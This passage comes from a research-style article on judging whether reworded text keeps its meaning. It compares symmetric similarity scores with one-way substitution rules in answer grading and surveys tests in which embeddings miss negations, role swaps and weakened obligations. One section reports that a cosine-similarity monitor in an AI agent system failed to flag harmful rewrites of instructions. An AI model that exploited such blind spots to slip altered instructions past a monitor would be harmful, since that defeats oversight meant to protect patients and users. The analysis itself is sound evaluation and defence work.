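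Acceptable substitution is also a yes-or-no relation, but the two texts have different roles. For a given purpose, a candidate is an acceptable substitute for a reference if it keeps everything in the reference that matters and adds nothing that would defeat the purpose. Suppose the model expands the leaflet sentence to "Stop taking the tablets and call your doctor if you develop a rash". A hospital that accepts extra advice if it is sound could print this in place of the original. If the longer sentence were the approved one, the shorter couldn't replace it, because patients would lose the advice to call their doctor.

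We need a scale for graded similarity to compare the three relations on the leaflet. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the scale used in the STS Benchmark, the most widely used test of sentence similarity. It runs from 0 for completely dissimilar sentences to 5 for sentences that mean the same thing. Sentences get a 4 if only unimportant details differ and a 3 if important information differs or is missing. Sentences that aren't equivalent get a 2 if they share some details and a 1 if they share only a topic. The scores below are what a careful reader might give using this scale.

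| Candidate | Similarity to the reference | Equivalent? | Acceptable for all patients? | Acceptable for someone who already has a rash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) rewording | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) omits the rash | 3 | no | no | yes |
| (c) adds "and a fever" | 3 | no | no | no |
| (d) reversal | 1 or 2 | no | no | no |
| (e) adds "and call your doctor" | 3 or 4 | no | yes, if the hospital allows extra advice | yes, on the same condition |

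Equivalence is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptability. Candidate (e) is acceptable but not equivalent, and a hospital might reject the equivalent rewording because some patients don't know the word "discontinue".

### What asymmetric judgments can't show

The main objection to the argument against embedding scores is that its premise is about graded similarity, while a check on preserved meaning often tests for equivalence. If the relation being tested is symmetric, as equivalence is, the test should be symmetric too, because a test whose verdict changes with the order of the two texts must be wrong in one of the orders.

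Some paraphrase detectors give different verdicts depending on which sentence comes first. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) tests a BERT model that reads two sentences as one sequence and decides whether they are paraphrases. Reversing the order changed the verdict for more than 3% of pairs, and training the model on both orders removed only about half of these reversals. Asymmetry in human similarity judgments wouldn't justify them, because Gleitman and colleagues found the same pattern when people used the word "identical", and identity is symmetric.

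Other tools also need true equivalence. Semantic entropy, a method for detecting unreliable answers, groups a model's answers by meaning, and a one-way relation wouldn't sort them into distinct groups.

The objection defeats the inference from psychology, but evaluators often ask about substitution rather than similarity. A teacher who marks an answer against an answer key wants to know whether the pupil has given at least what the key requires. The comparison has a direction because the task makes the key the standard, and this argument doesn't depend on Tversky's experiments.

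### Omissions and additions

Suppose a reference states four facts and a candidate repeats three of them. In the reverse case, the reference states those three facts and the candidate states all four. Counting facts the way token scores count words gives the following results.

| Score | Four-fact reference, three-fact candidate (omission) | Three-fact reference, four-fact candidate (addition) |
|---|---|---|
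| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Cosine of 0/1 fact vectors | 0.866 | 0.866 |

F1 stays the same when the two texts swap roles, as it did for the leaflet sentence and its shortened version. If the longer text has *n* facts and the shorter one lacks *k* of them, F1 is 2(*n*−*k*)/(2*n*−*k*) either way. Every symmetric score gives the two cases the same number, however good the underlying model is. The teacher with the answer key would want to accept the addition and reject the omission, but no threshold on such a score can do both.

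The result is limited because it compares checks that use different references. In practice, the reference is usually fixed, and the omission and the addition occur in different candidates. Against a four-fact reference, a candidate that omits one fact has an F1 of 6/7 = 0.857, and one that adds a fact has an F1 of 8/9 = 0.889. A threshold of 0.87 would reject the omission and accept the addition, even though F1 is symmetric.

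Symmetry doesn't limit a score if no pair of texts appears in both orders. We could take any directional score, assign its value to the reverse order as well, and get a symmetric score that produces the same result in every check. Symmetry does limit a score when one threshold is used for many references and the score depends only on something like the number of facts. With F1, a hospital can't accept a missing fact in its four-fact sentences while rejecting an extra fact in its three-fact sentences, because both get the same score.

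The fixed-reference case also shows that F1 penalizes one added fact slightly less than one omitted fact, regardless of which error matters more to the user. The gap shrinks as the reference gets longer. With ten facts in the reference, F1 is 0.952 after one addition and 0.947 after one omission.

### Answer equivalence

Researchers have defined when one answer can substitute for another in question answering, where systems often answer in a few words. The usual scores were exact match and token F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and a reference. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, objected that both scores are symmetric and ignore the question. In one of their examples, the question is what, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference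 is "infrequent rain", and the answer "rain" gets a token F1 of 0.67.

They call their alternative answer equivalence, although it is a form of substitution and isn't symmetric. Given a question and a passage that contains both answers, a second answer is good in place of the first if it meets two conditions:

- It contains at least the same relevant information as the first answer.
- It adds no misleading information and no excess of superfluous information.

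One example is the question of why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is "location", and the candidate answer is that the city lies where several big floral regions meet. The candidate can replace the reference because it adds relevant detail, but the reference can't replace the candidate without losing that detail. The token F1 is 0.14 in both directions.

Whether one answer can replace another also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, because the question already contains the word "teachers", but not if the question is about schools.

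To collect human verdicts, Bulian and colleagues showed raters the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate, and asked up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
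4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

The rating ended after a "yes" to either of the first two questions. A candidate passed if the rater answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The instructions avoided the word "equivalence", which raters might have understood in different ways.

The researchers collected 23,260 ratings on 17,655 examples from SQuAD, leaving out answers that matched a reference exactly. Exact match would have rejected all the remaining pairs, but raters accepted 55% of them. Rule-based graders still reject correct answers in mathematics. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by one such grader were correct.

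The raters applied the standard consistently. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84 out of 1. People can therefore agree on a one-way, question-dependent judgment when the instructions define it explicitly.

Bulian and colleagues then trained BERT on 9,090 of the examples to predict the verdict from the two answers and the question. The table shows how often this matcher and other scores agreed with the raters on the test set. The thresholds for BERTScore and token F1 were tuned on the training examples.

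| Method | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 70.9% |
| Token F1 | 82.9% |
| Trained matcher, made symmetric | 84.6% |
| Trained matcher | 89.7% |

Making the matcher symmetric lowered its score by about 5 percentage points on the test set and 2.4 on a smaller development set. This is some of the most direct evidence that symmetry causes errors. The symmetric version is still almost 14 points ahead of BERTScore, so direction explains only a minor part of the matcher's lead over BERTScore. But the symmetric version is less than 2 points ahead of token F1, so direction explains most of the matcher's lead over token F1.

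Adding the question helped less than direction did. On answers from one system, the matcher agreed with raters 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers and 90.7% when also given the question. Adding the passage as well lowered agreement to 89.5%. The researchers estimate that only 2% to 3% of examples need a close look at the passage, so the model may have had too few to learn from.

All these answers were short phrases copied from a passage. When the researchers tried the matcher on models that write their own answers, it generally accepted answers with extra details, such as a middle name or a more exact date. Models can invent such details, so a rule that allows relevant additions also needs a way to check that they are true, and the reference is often not enough for this.

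### How graders treat omissions and additions now

LLM judges have since taken over much of this work. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate and returns a verdict. The instructions determine how the judge should treat omissions and additions.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-way rule to grade answers to SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it. If the reference answer is the footballer Wout Weghorst, an answer that adds the minutes of his goals is still correct, but one that names a second scorer is wrong. The researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two.

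Additions are still hard to grade under this rule. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, ran the same grader ten times on each answer and examined the answers on which its verdicts varied most. One recurring type was a correct answer with extra information, such as a governor's name followed by his dates in office.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) defines a match as equivalence to the reference in the context of the question, which is a symmetric relation. But its human annotators were told to accept an answer more or less specific than the reference only if it included everything in the reference. This rule is one-way, so it tests whether the answer can substitute for the reference rather than whether the two are equivalent.

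Having a reference made a large difference in their results. On mathematics problems, the language model DeepSeek-V3 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.98 with a rule-based check when given the reference and 0.72 without it. For questions with answers in ordinary language, recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers kept only questions that were specific and had a single correct answer, which removed many of the cases where substitution is hard to judge.

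Other graders use different rules. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a test on scientific documents, the judge must reject answers that omit required information. The grading prompt in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) allows minor omissions, such as a redundant title. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a science olympiad prompt that requires actual equivalence, which suits answers such as numbers and chemical formulas.

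| Grading rule | If the candidate omits something | If the candidate adds something |
|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | reject if it is relevant | accept if relevant, reject if misleading or excessive |
| Wei and colleagues | mark as "not attempted" | accept unless it contradicts the reference |
| Chandak and colleagues, human annotators | reject | accept |
| *SciEGQA* | reject if it is required | reject if it introduces a substantive error |
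| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | accept if minor | accept unless it contradicts the reference or question |
| *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* | accept only if still equivalent | accept only if still equivalent |

Most of these rules are stricter about omissions than about additions. *CompassVerifier* (2025) instead prompts the model to first determine whether the question requires the whole reference answer or allows a partial match.

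LLM judges can apply both kinds of rule fairly reliably. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge that tested for equivalence agreed with a human reviewer on 120 of 124 answers. The majority vote of judges given the *SciEGQA* prompt agreed with people on 184 of 200.

An evaluator can also remove direction by accident. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric that prompts a judge twice, swapping the order of the reference and the answer, and averages the two grades to cancel any preference for position. But if both prompts treat the two texts alike, the average stays the same when the reference and the answer trade roles. An answer that omits a detail then gets the same grade as one that adds it.

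The remaining errors depend on the grader. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal questions, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference, so the judge was stricter about omissions than people were.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared several graders, including the 2022 matcher, with human labels on 384 answers. It measured each grader's average score for wrong answers, and how far the grader's average for correct answers fell below 1.

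| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Shortfall on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained matcher from 2022 | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| Three LLM judges that see the references | 0.027 to 0.071 | 0.161 to 0.198 |
| FactForm, the researchers' own grader | 0.073 | 0.082 |

The older matcher was mainly too lenient, which fits its earlier tendency to accept added details. The LLM judges were too strict, but a rule about omissions may not be the main reason. The human labels recorded whether an answer was true, and about 30% of the answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong were factually correct. A judge that is given only an incomplete or outdated reference will reject some of these correct answers, whatever rule it follows.

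FactForm compares the answer with the reference and also looks up evidence. Its score depends partly on which of the two is more specific. An answer that is more specific than the reference and consistent with it gets full marks before any check for factual errors. If the evidence is inconclusive, a less specific answer gets 0.85, and one that gives only some of several requested items gets 0.6.

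### Whether to copy human asymmetry

An engineer who wants a directional score could try to copy the asymmetry Tversky described. But with the candidate as subject, his focusing hypothesis (α larger than β) means that additions lower the score more than omissions do, and most of these grading rules require the opposite.

The next table applies Tversky's ratio model to a four-fact reference, with all facts equally salient.

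| Weights | Candidate omits one fact | Candidate adds one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like (α = ¾, β = ¼) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| F1 (α = β = ½) | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Recall (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Precision (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the human-like score accepts the omission and rejects the addition. A score for grading against an answer key should do the opposite, so recall would be a better choice there. When a summary is checked against its source document, it needn't cover the whole document, so precision is closer to what an evaluator needs. The right weights therefore depend on the task.

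The human pattern doesn't even determine a single policy, because someone can ask how similar the candidate is to the reference or how similar the reference is to the candidate. The second question makes the reference the subject, which puts the larger weight on omissions. An engineer would still have to choose between the two questions, and choosing well requires knowing which error matters more.

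Fixed weights for omissions and additions also cannot handle the leaflet. "And a fever" and "and call your doctor" are both additions, but the first is dangerous, while the second could be useful advice. If the two additions are equally salient, every version of the ratio model gives them the same score. Telling them apart requires knowing what each addition would make a patient do.

Human-like asymmetry would be a sensible target for predicting people's impressions, such as whether shoppers will find one product similar to another, but checking that meaning is preserved is a different task.

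### What the benchmark raters judged

Developers often judge embedding models by how closely their cosine similarities match human ratings of sentence pairs. Feng and Watanabe's point that such ratings can't test direction applies to most of the standard datasets, because of how researchers collected them.

The STS Benchmark draws on a series of competitions that began in 2012. For the first, *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) assumed "symmetric graded equivalence". They contrasted it with entailment, where a car is a vehicle but a vehicle isn't necessarily a car. They considered sentence pairs from entailment tests but left them out to avoid biasing the task, because the second sentence was typically much shorter than the first. Those pairs would have been among the best for comparing omissions with additions.

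The rating scale doesn't record direction either. A 3 means that important information differs or is missing, but doesn't specify which sentence lacks it. Five people usually rated each pair, and the organisers averaged their ratings. Some of the Spanish data also used a scale that merged levels 3 and 4. Cer and colleagues note that this removed the distinction between important and unimportant details. *MedSTS* (2018) averages two experts' ratings of clinical text on the same scale, so a missing drug warning can get the same score as an added one.

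Averages also hide disagreement among raters. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) collected 15 new ratings each for pairs from the STS Benchmark. The ratings for one pair ranged from 0.5 to 4.5, so a single score for that pair reflects few of the raters' judgments.

SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs, comes closer to a test of direction. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) reports that ten people rated how related the sentences in each pair were, with five people seeing each order. The researchers varied the order partly to control for bias from reading one sentence first. They averaged all ten ratings, which removed any effect of order from the published score.

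The individual ratings could still reveal a small effect. SICK has 2,821 pairs with an entailment label. If ratings of the same pair typically vary by about 1 point, the difference between the two orders, averaged over all these pairs, would have a standard error of about 0.01 points. Five ratings per order are too few to test each pair separately. The experiment in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* could do this for its comparisons because it had about ten times as many.

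SICK also shows that a high relatedness rating from people doesn't mean two sentences are equivalent. Of its 1,424 contradictory pairs, 92% have an average rating between 3 and 5, the upper half of the scale. In one pair, rated 3.6, the first sentence describes boys playing outdoors while a man smiles nearby, and the second says that no boy is playing and no man is smiling. A model could reproduce these ratings perfectly and still give a high score to a contradictory substitute such as "Keep taking the tablets".

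Some datasets record the direction of entailment. Negri, Marchetti and colleagues (2012) organised a task in which systems labelled pairs of texts in different languages as forward entailment, backward entailment, entailment in both directions, or no entailment. These labels distinguish equivalence from one-way entailment, and "forward" becomes "backward" when the two texts are swapped.

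## How embedding scores respond when meaning changes

The most misleading of the leaflet sentences, "Keep taking the tablets if you develop a rash", reverses the instruction by changing one word, without omitting or adding anything. Ordinary sentence pairs can't show why it would still score high enough to pass, because texts that differ more in meaning usually differ more in wording too. Researchers have therefore built tests that change the meaning but keep nearly all the words.

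### One-word changes to the law

In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, one on car insurance and one on road safety. Replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), for example, turns a duty into an option. Other edits removed a "not", swapped the insurer and the insured, changed "before" to "after", or multiplied an amount by ten. On average, 93% of the words that occurred in either version occurred in both.

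Developers often test a score by checking that a sentence gets the highest value when paired with itself and the lowest when paired with an unrelated sentence. A simple count of shared words passes both tests. Baral uses these two values as the ends of a scale and measures how far an edit moves the score along it. For a score *m*, a sentence *s*, its edited version *s*′ and an unrelated sentence *u*, the margin is

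$$\frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

A margin of 0 means that the edited sentence scores as high as the original, and a margin of 1 means that it scores as low as an unrelated sentence. With one version of BERTScore, the average scores were 1.000 for the original, 0.982 for the edited sentence and 0.193 for the unrelated one, so the margin is (1 − 0.982)/(1 − 0.193) = 0.022.

| Score | Original with itself | With edited version | With unrelated sentence | Margin |
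|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| BERTScore recall | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.023 |
| Cosine, most sensitive embedding model | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Entailment, original to edited | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Entailment, edited to original | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| Entailment, lower of the two directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

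All seven embedding-based scores had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, smaller than the margin for a plain word count. They ranked the original above the edited sentence every time, but a threshold check also requires a usable gap between the two scores. Two-way entailment had by far the largest margin but got the order right slightly less often, in 93% of cases. It would also have failed the usual test with identical sentences, because the entailment model's average probability for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.78.

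Some edits were easier to detect than others. Averaged over the 13 scores in the test, the margin was 0.33 for removing "not", 0.24 for replacing "must" with "may", and only 0.04 for swapping the insurer and the insured, which reverses who owes what to whom.

Comparing the scores with human ratings didn't reveal the problem. Baral also used 297 insurance clauses that a language model had simplified and five law students had rated for how well they preserved legal meaning. On the 89 clauses set aside for testing, the difference in length between the original and simplified clauses correlated with the ratings at 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the best embedding-based score and 0.40 for two-way entailment. Length predicted the ratings well because the students took off a point for each error, and the most common error was an omission, which shortens the text. On the edited statutes, however, length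 had a margin of only 0.01.

The test contains no faithful rewordings, an important gap that Baral acknowledges. If every faithful rewording scored above 0.99, a score of 0.982 would still be low enough to flag an edited sentence. The test can't show whether faithful rewordings score that high, or how many of them the entailment model would reject. Entailment models also train on many sentence pairs that differ by a negation or a quantity, so the large margin may partly reflect that training.

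### Separating meaning from wording

A test with faithful rewordings also needs to control for lexical overlap. People can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but they usually reword it faithfully by replacing most of its words. If a test compares typical reversals with typical rewordings, lexical overlap is a confounder, because a low score could be a response to the meaning or to the number of new words.

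In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated meaning from word overlap by crossing them in a 2 × 2 design. The example below applies this design to "Stop taking the tablets if you develop a rash". The fractions show how many words the two sentences share, out of all the different words in the pair.

| | High overlap (8/10) | Low overlap (4/12) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Stop taking the tablets if you get a rash." | "If a rash appears, discontinue the medication." |
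| Opposite meaning | "Keep taking the tablets if you develop a rash." | "If a rash appears, continue the medication." |

A fair test compares sentences in the same column, while a naive one compares the lower left cell with the upper right. Frias built sets of sentences for the fair test from 20 starting sentences, half for judging whether two hypotheses differ and half for judging whether a rewrite keeps a constraint, which gave 80 pairs. Nine embedding model configurations scored the pairs, giving 18 combinations of configuration and task.

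The results are AUROC values. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. Suppose two same-meaning pairs score 0.70 and 0.90, and two opposite-meaning pairs score 0.80 and 0.95. The same-meaning pair scores higher in only one of the four possible comparisons, 0.90 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 0.25. A value of 1 means that the same-meaning pair always scores higher, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that it always scores lower.

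| What the comparison contrasts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| High-overlap reversals with low-overlap rewordings (naive) | 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Same with opposite meaning, at similar overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| High with low overlap, for the same kind of meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Full reversals with paraphrases, both at high overlap, for the two best models | 0.79 to 0.90 |

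When word overlap wasn't controlled, the models scored sentences with reversed meaning as closer to the original than paraphrases were. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the same models ranged from no better than chance to fairly good at telling them apart. The best two usually succeeded, so embeddings can represent the difference.

When Frias compared reversals with rewordings at matched overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without that matching, a typical reversal moved the embedding less than a typical rewording in all 180 comparisons. Because of the same confounder, Frias nearly concluded, wrongly, that the models were insensitive to meaning.

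A good AUROC at matched overlap still doesn't give an engineer a usable threshold. The best threshold for high-overlap pairs differed from the best for low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, with a median of 0.26. Frias also tried five fixed thresholds taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of reversed pairs rejected, had a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for chance, and never exceeded 0.70.

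The dataset is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design. One annotator supplied the labels, and one language model generated the sentences in a single style. For most individual models, the uncertainty range includes chance level. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the difference between the naive and the matched comparison, but the exact ranking of the models could easily change with new sentences.

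### A deployed check and its failed repairs

Frias examined a check in an AI agent system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 harmful changes, all of which had a cosine of 0.83 or higher. One of them, with a cosine of 0.96, turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it.

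A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The 15 faithful rewrites in the test had cosines from 0.87 to 0.99, well inside the range of the harmful ones. Even a threshold chosen using the correct answers reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58. The check did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on changed quantities, with an AUROC of at most 0.16 for each. For negation, the AUROC was about 0.44, a little below chance.

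The harmful changes came in two sets, one from a separate session without access to the researchers' earlier examples or code. Frias used them to test three repairs: a better embedding model, a rule that uses both cosine and lexical overlap, and an entailment model in place of the cosine.

| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Better embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Rule combining cosine with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
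| Entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

In every row, 0.5 is chance level. The combined rule looked promising on the first set, where faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of their words with the originals. It no longer worked on the second set, where they shared 6% to 79%, because its correction depended on faithful rewrites having a typical amount of overlap. A team that tested the rule only on its own examples would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

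### Negation and role reversal

Larger tests cover more kinds of change. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. In one example, the original is "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the paraphrase is "The snake bites the tiger". Swapping the roles in the paraphrase gives the edited sentence, "The tiger bites the snake". A good similarity score should be higher for the original and the paraphrase than for the original and the edited sentence. Two annotators checked 200 edited sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

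*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to more than 275 languages. It tests whether an embedding model places a sentence in another language closer to the matching English sentence or to an edited version of it. The two English sentences differ by only one edit, so they share about equally few words with a sentence in Romansh or Japanese, and shared wording can't determine the outcome as it can in an English-only test.

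No model chose correctly every time. Across all three collections of text, the models found added negations easiest to detect. They had more trouble with swapped roles, antonyms (such as "bad" for "good") and broader terms (such as "bird" for "penguin"). Larger models built on text-generating language models did no better than smaller ones. In one collection, average performance was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although each edit still changed only one sentence. The models are therefore more likely to miss a single wrong instruction in a whole leaflet than on its own.

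People wrote or translated the original English sentences in this test, but a program produced the edited ones, which sometimes read oddly. A model could therefore score the original higher just because it reads better, so the remaining errors are stronger evidence that models miss changes in meaning. As with the edited statutes and the deployed check, negation wasn't the hardest change for embeddings to detect, although it is their best-known weakness.

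How well embedding similarity detects negation depends heavily on the model and the text. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted "not" into some copies of a sentence and an article such as "the" into others, so both changes added one word. They then measured how much the two distributions of cosine similarity overlapped, where 0 means separate and 1 means identical. For a Dutch model, the overlap was 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of skills but 0.94 on English web text. For two other models, it exceeded 0.9 on every collection. The words were inserted at random places, often making the text ungrammatical, so the test measures sensitivity to the word "not" more than understanding of negated sentences.

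*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared people's similarity ratings with cosine similarities from four language models. The study paired each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that keeps the meaning, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with a version that swaps the roles, "The author saved the lawyer". The 117 participants rated the passive version as more similar to the original, but the cosine was higher for the swapped version in all four models.

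The models also scored the swapped version as more similar to the original than a faithful rewording with different nouns and a different verb, "The attorney rescued the writer". People rated that rewording about as similar to the original as the passive version. They rated the swapped version no higher than a sentence with both swapped roles and different words, so in this task shared words added almost nothing to people's ratings when the roles were swapped.

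This difference between human judgments and cosine similarity is larger than any asymmetry in the country experiments, and it has nothing to do with the order of comparison. But the four models, the newest of which date from 2023, were trained only to predict words, not to compare sentences. The multilingual test is therefore a better guide to how current embedding models handle roles.

### When a distinction is present but counts for little

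An embedding can contain information that barely affects its cosine with other embeddings. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from the embedding. If the probe can predict a property that the cosine doesn't reflect, the embedding must encode that property in some form.

Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven embedding models released between 2021 and 2026 on sentences from film reviews. Probes classified sentences as positive or negative with 77% to 91% accuracy on the main dataset. But the average cosine was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for pairs of sentences with the same sentiment than for pairs with opposite sentiments. A small gap alone doesn't prove that cosine ignores a property, because two reviews can differ in much besides sentiment. In a related test, even the topic of news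 articles produced a gap of only 0.02 to 0.08.

The direction that separates positive from negative sentences accounts for 2% to 7% of the total variance in the embeddings, in the four models for which Moghadasi reports this figure. The cosine adds up contributions from all directions, so the others usually outweigh this one, but a probe can give those other directions no weight.

*Perceptual Reality Transformer* (Lin, 2025) gives a small example of how this produces a wrong ranking. Suppose an embedding consists of a vector of length 1 for the content as worded and one extra number for a qualification, such as whether an instruction is to stop (ε) or to continue (−ε). Let *u* be the content part of the reference, *u*′ the content part of a faithful rewording, and ρ the cosine between *u* and *u*′.

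- Reference: *q* = (*u*, ε)
- Faithful rewording: *p* = (*u*′, ε)
- Reversal in the original words: *n* = (*u*, −ε)

All three embeddings have length √(1 + ε²), so the difference between the two cosines is

$$\cos(q,p)-\cos(q,n)=\frac{(\rho+\varepsilon^2)-(1-\varepsilon^2)}{1+\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\rho-1+2\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

The reversal scores higher than the faithful rewording whenever 2ε² is smaller than 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the faithful rewording scores 0.94/1.04 = 0.90 and the reversal scores 0.96/1.04 = 0.92, although a probe that uses only the last number would classify both correctly.

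The same example can explain the results at matched overlap. If the reversal also uses the new wording, its embedding is (*u*′, −ε), and its cosine with the reference is 0.86/1.04 = 0.83. The faithful rewording then scores higher by 2ε²/(1 + ε²), which is positive however small ε is. A distinction with little weight can therefore determine which text scores higher when both share equally many words with the reference, but be outweighed by wording when a faithful text uses new words and a harmful one repeats the old ones.

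Lin didn't fit this example to real models, but did compare probes with cosine similarity on 672 artificial sentence sets, which covered distinctions such as whether a pattern was seen or imagined and whether it was moving. With the sentence-embedding model MiniLM, cosine similarity always handled negation correctly, but it always chose wrongly on duration, motion, location and control when the wrong sentence repeated the original's wording. The probes averaged 84% for the same model. Unlike cosine similarity, they were trained on examples of each distinction, so the two results don't measure the same ability.

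Studies of models that embed text together with images or sounds have measured the effect of negation more directly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measures the distance between text embeddings in audio models as one minus their cosine similarity. Reversing a description's polarity moved its embedding 0.30 times as far as replacing one sound with another, on average across five models, and 0.12 times as far in a sixth. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can find a direction for negation in the text embeddings of CLIP, a widely used image and text model, and that researchers can shift an embedding along it.

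In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that such a direction hardly affects CLIP's rankings of photographs. CLIP typically ranks photographs in nearly the same order for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog", with a rank correlation of 0.94 across object categories. For queries of the form "no X", it ranked a photograph without X above one with X only 11% of the time. Versions fine-tuned for negation or for how words combine did so between 9% and 19% of the time.

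The researchers then split a query's embedding into the part that the named object explains and the remainder, which includes the negation. Multiplying the remainder by larger and larger numbers raised the success rate from 12% to about 66%. The negation was present in the original embedding but had too little weight to change the ranking. A simpler method succeeded 89% of the time. It used CLIP only to estimate the probability *p* that the object is present, then computed 1 − *p* outside the model.

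Giving the remainder more weight doesn't always help. For queries such as "neither an umbrella nor a person", it pointed the wrong way, and multiplying it didn't correct the ranking. Denning and colleagues also had limited success in reading roles from the vectors they compared. Most of their classifiers had an accuracy below 60%, where chance is 50%. A classifier using one attention head in BERT, a component that controls how much each word draws on the others, reached 79%. In that case the model contained information about the roles, but little of it reached the vector for the whole sentence.

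### What it costs to change the weights

If a decisive distinction has too little weight, an obvious remedy is to give it more. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes one way to do this for negation without retraining the embedding model. It multiplies each dimension *i* of both embeddings by a weight *wᵢ*, with larger weights for dimensions that help to detect negation, and then takes the cosine:

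$$\cos_w(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2u_iv_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2v_i^2}}$$

In Lin's example, doubling the last number from 0.2 to 0.4 gives the faithful rewording a score of 1.06/1.16 = 0.91 and the reversal 0.84/1.16 = 0.72. The ranking is now correct, though the score is still symmetric. But real embeddings rarely keep one distinction in one dimension. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) argue that linguistic properties depend on weighted combinations of many dimensions, which the ordinary cosine doesn't reflect.

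Giving one distinction more weight in an embedding leaves less weight for the others. Moghadasi trained a small extra network that moves the embeddings of sentences with the same sentiment closer together. The sentiment direction then accounted for 86% to 97% of the variance, and searches for sentences with the same sentiment improved greatly. But on the STS Benchmark, the rank correlation with human ratings fell by 38 to 41 points out of 100 for the three models tested. Joining the new embedding to the old one reduced the loss to between 2 and 12 points.

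Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four embedding models on questions and answers, with and without extra pairs of sentences that differed by a negation, a swapped role or a spatial relation. With the extra pairs, the models learned to separate sentences with nearly the same words, but a standard measure of search quality fell by 8% to 9% for three of the models and by 40% for the fourth.

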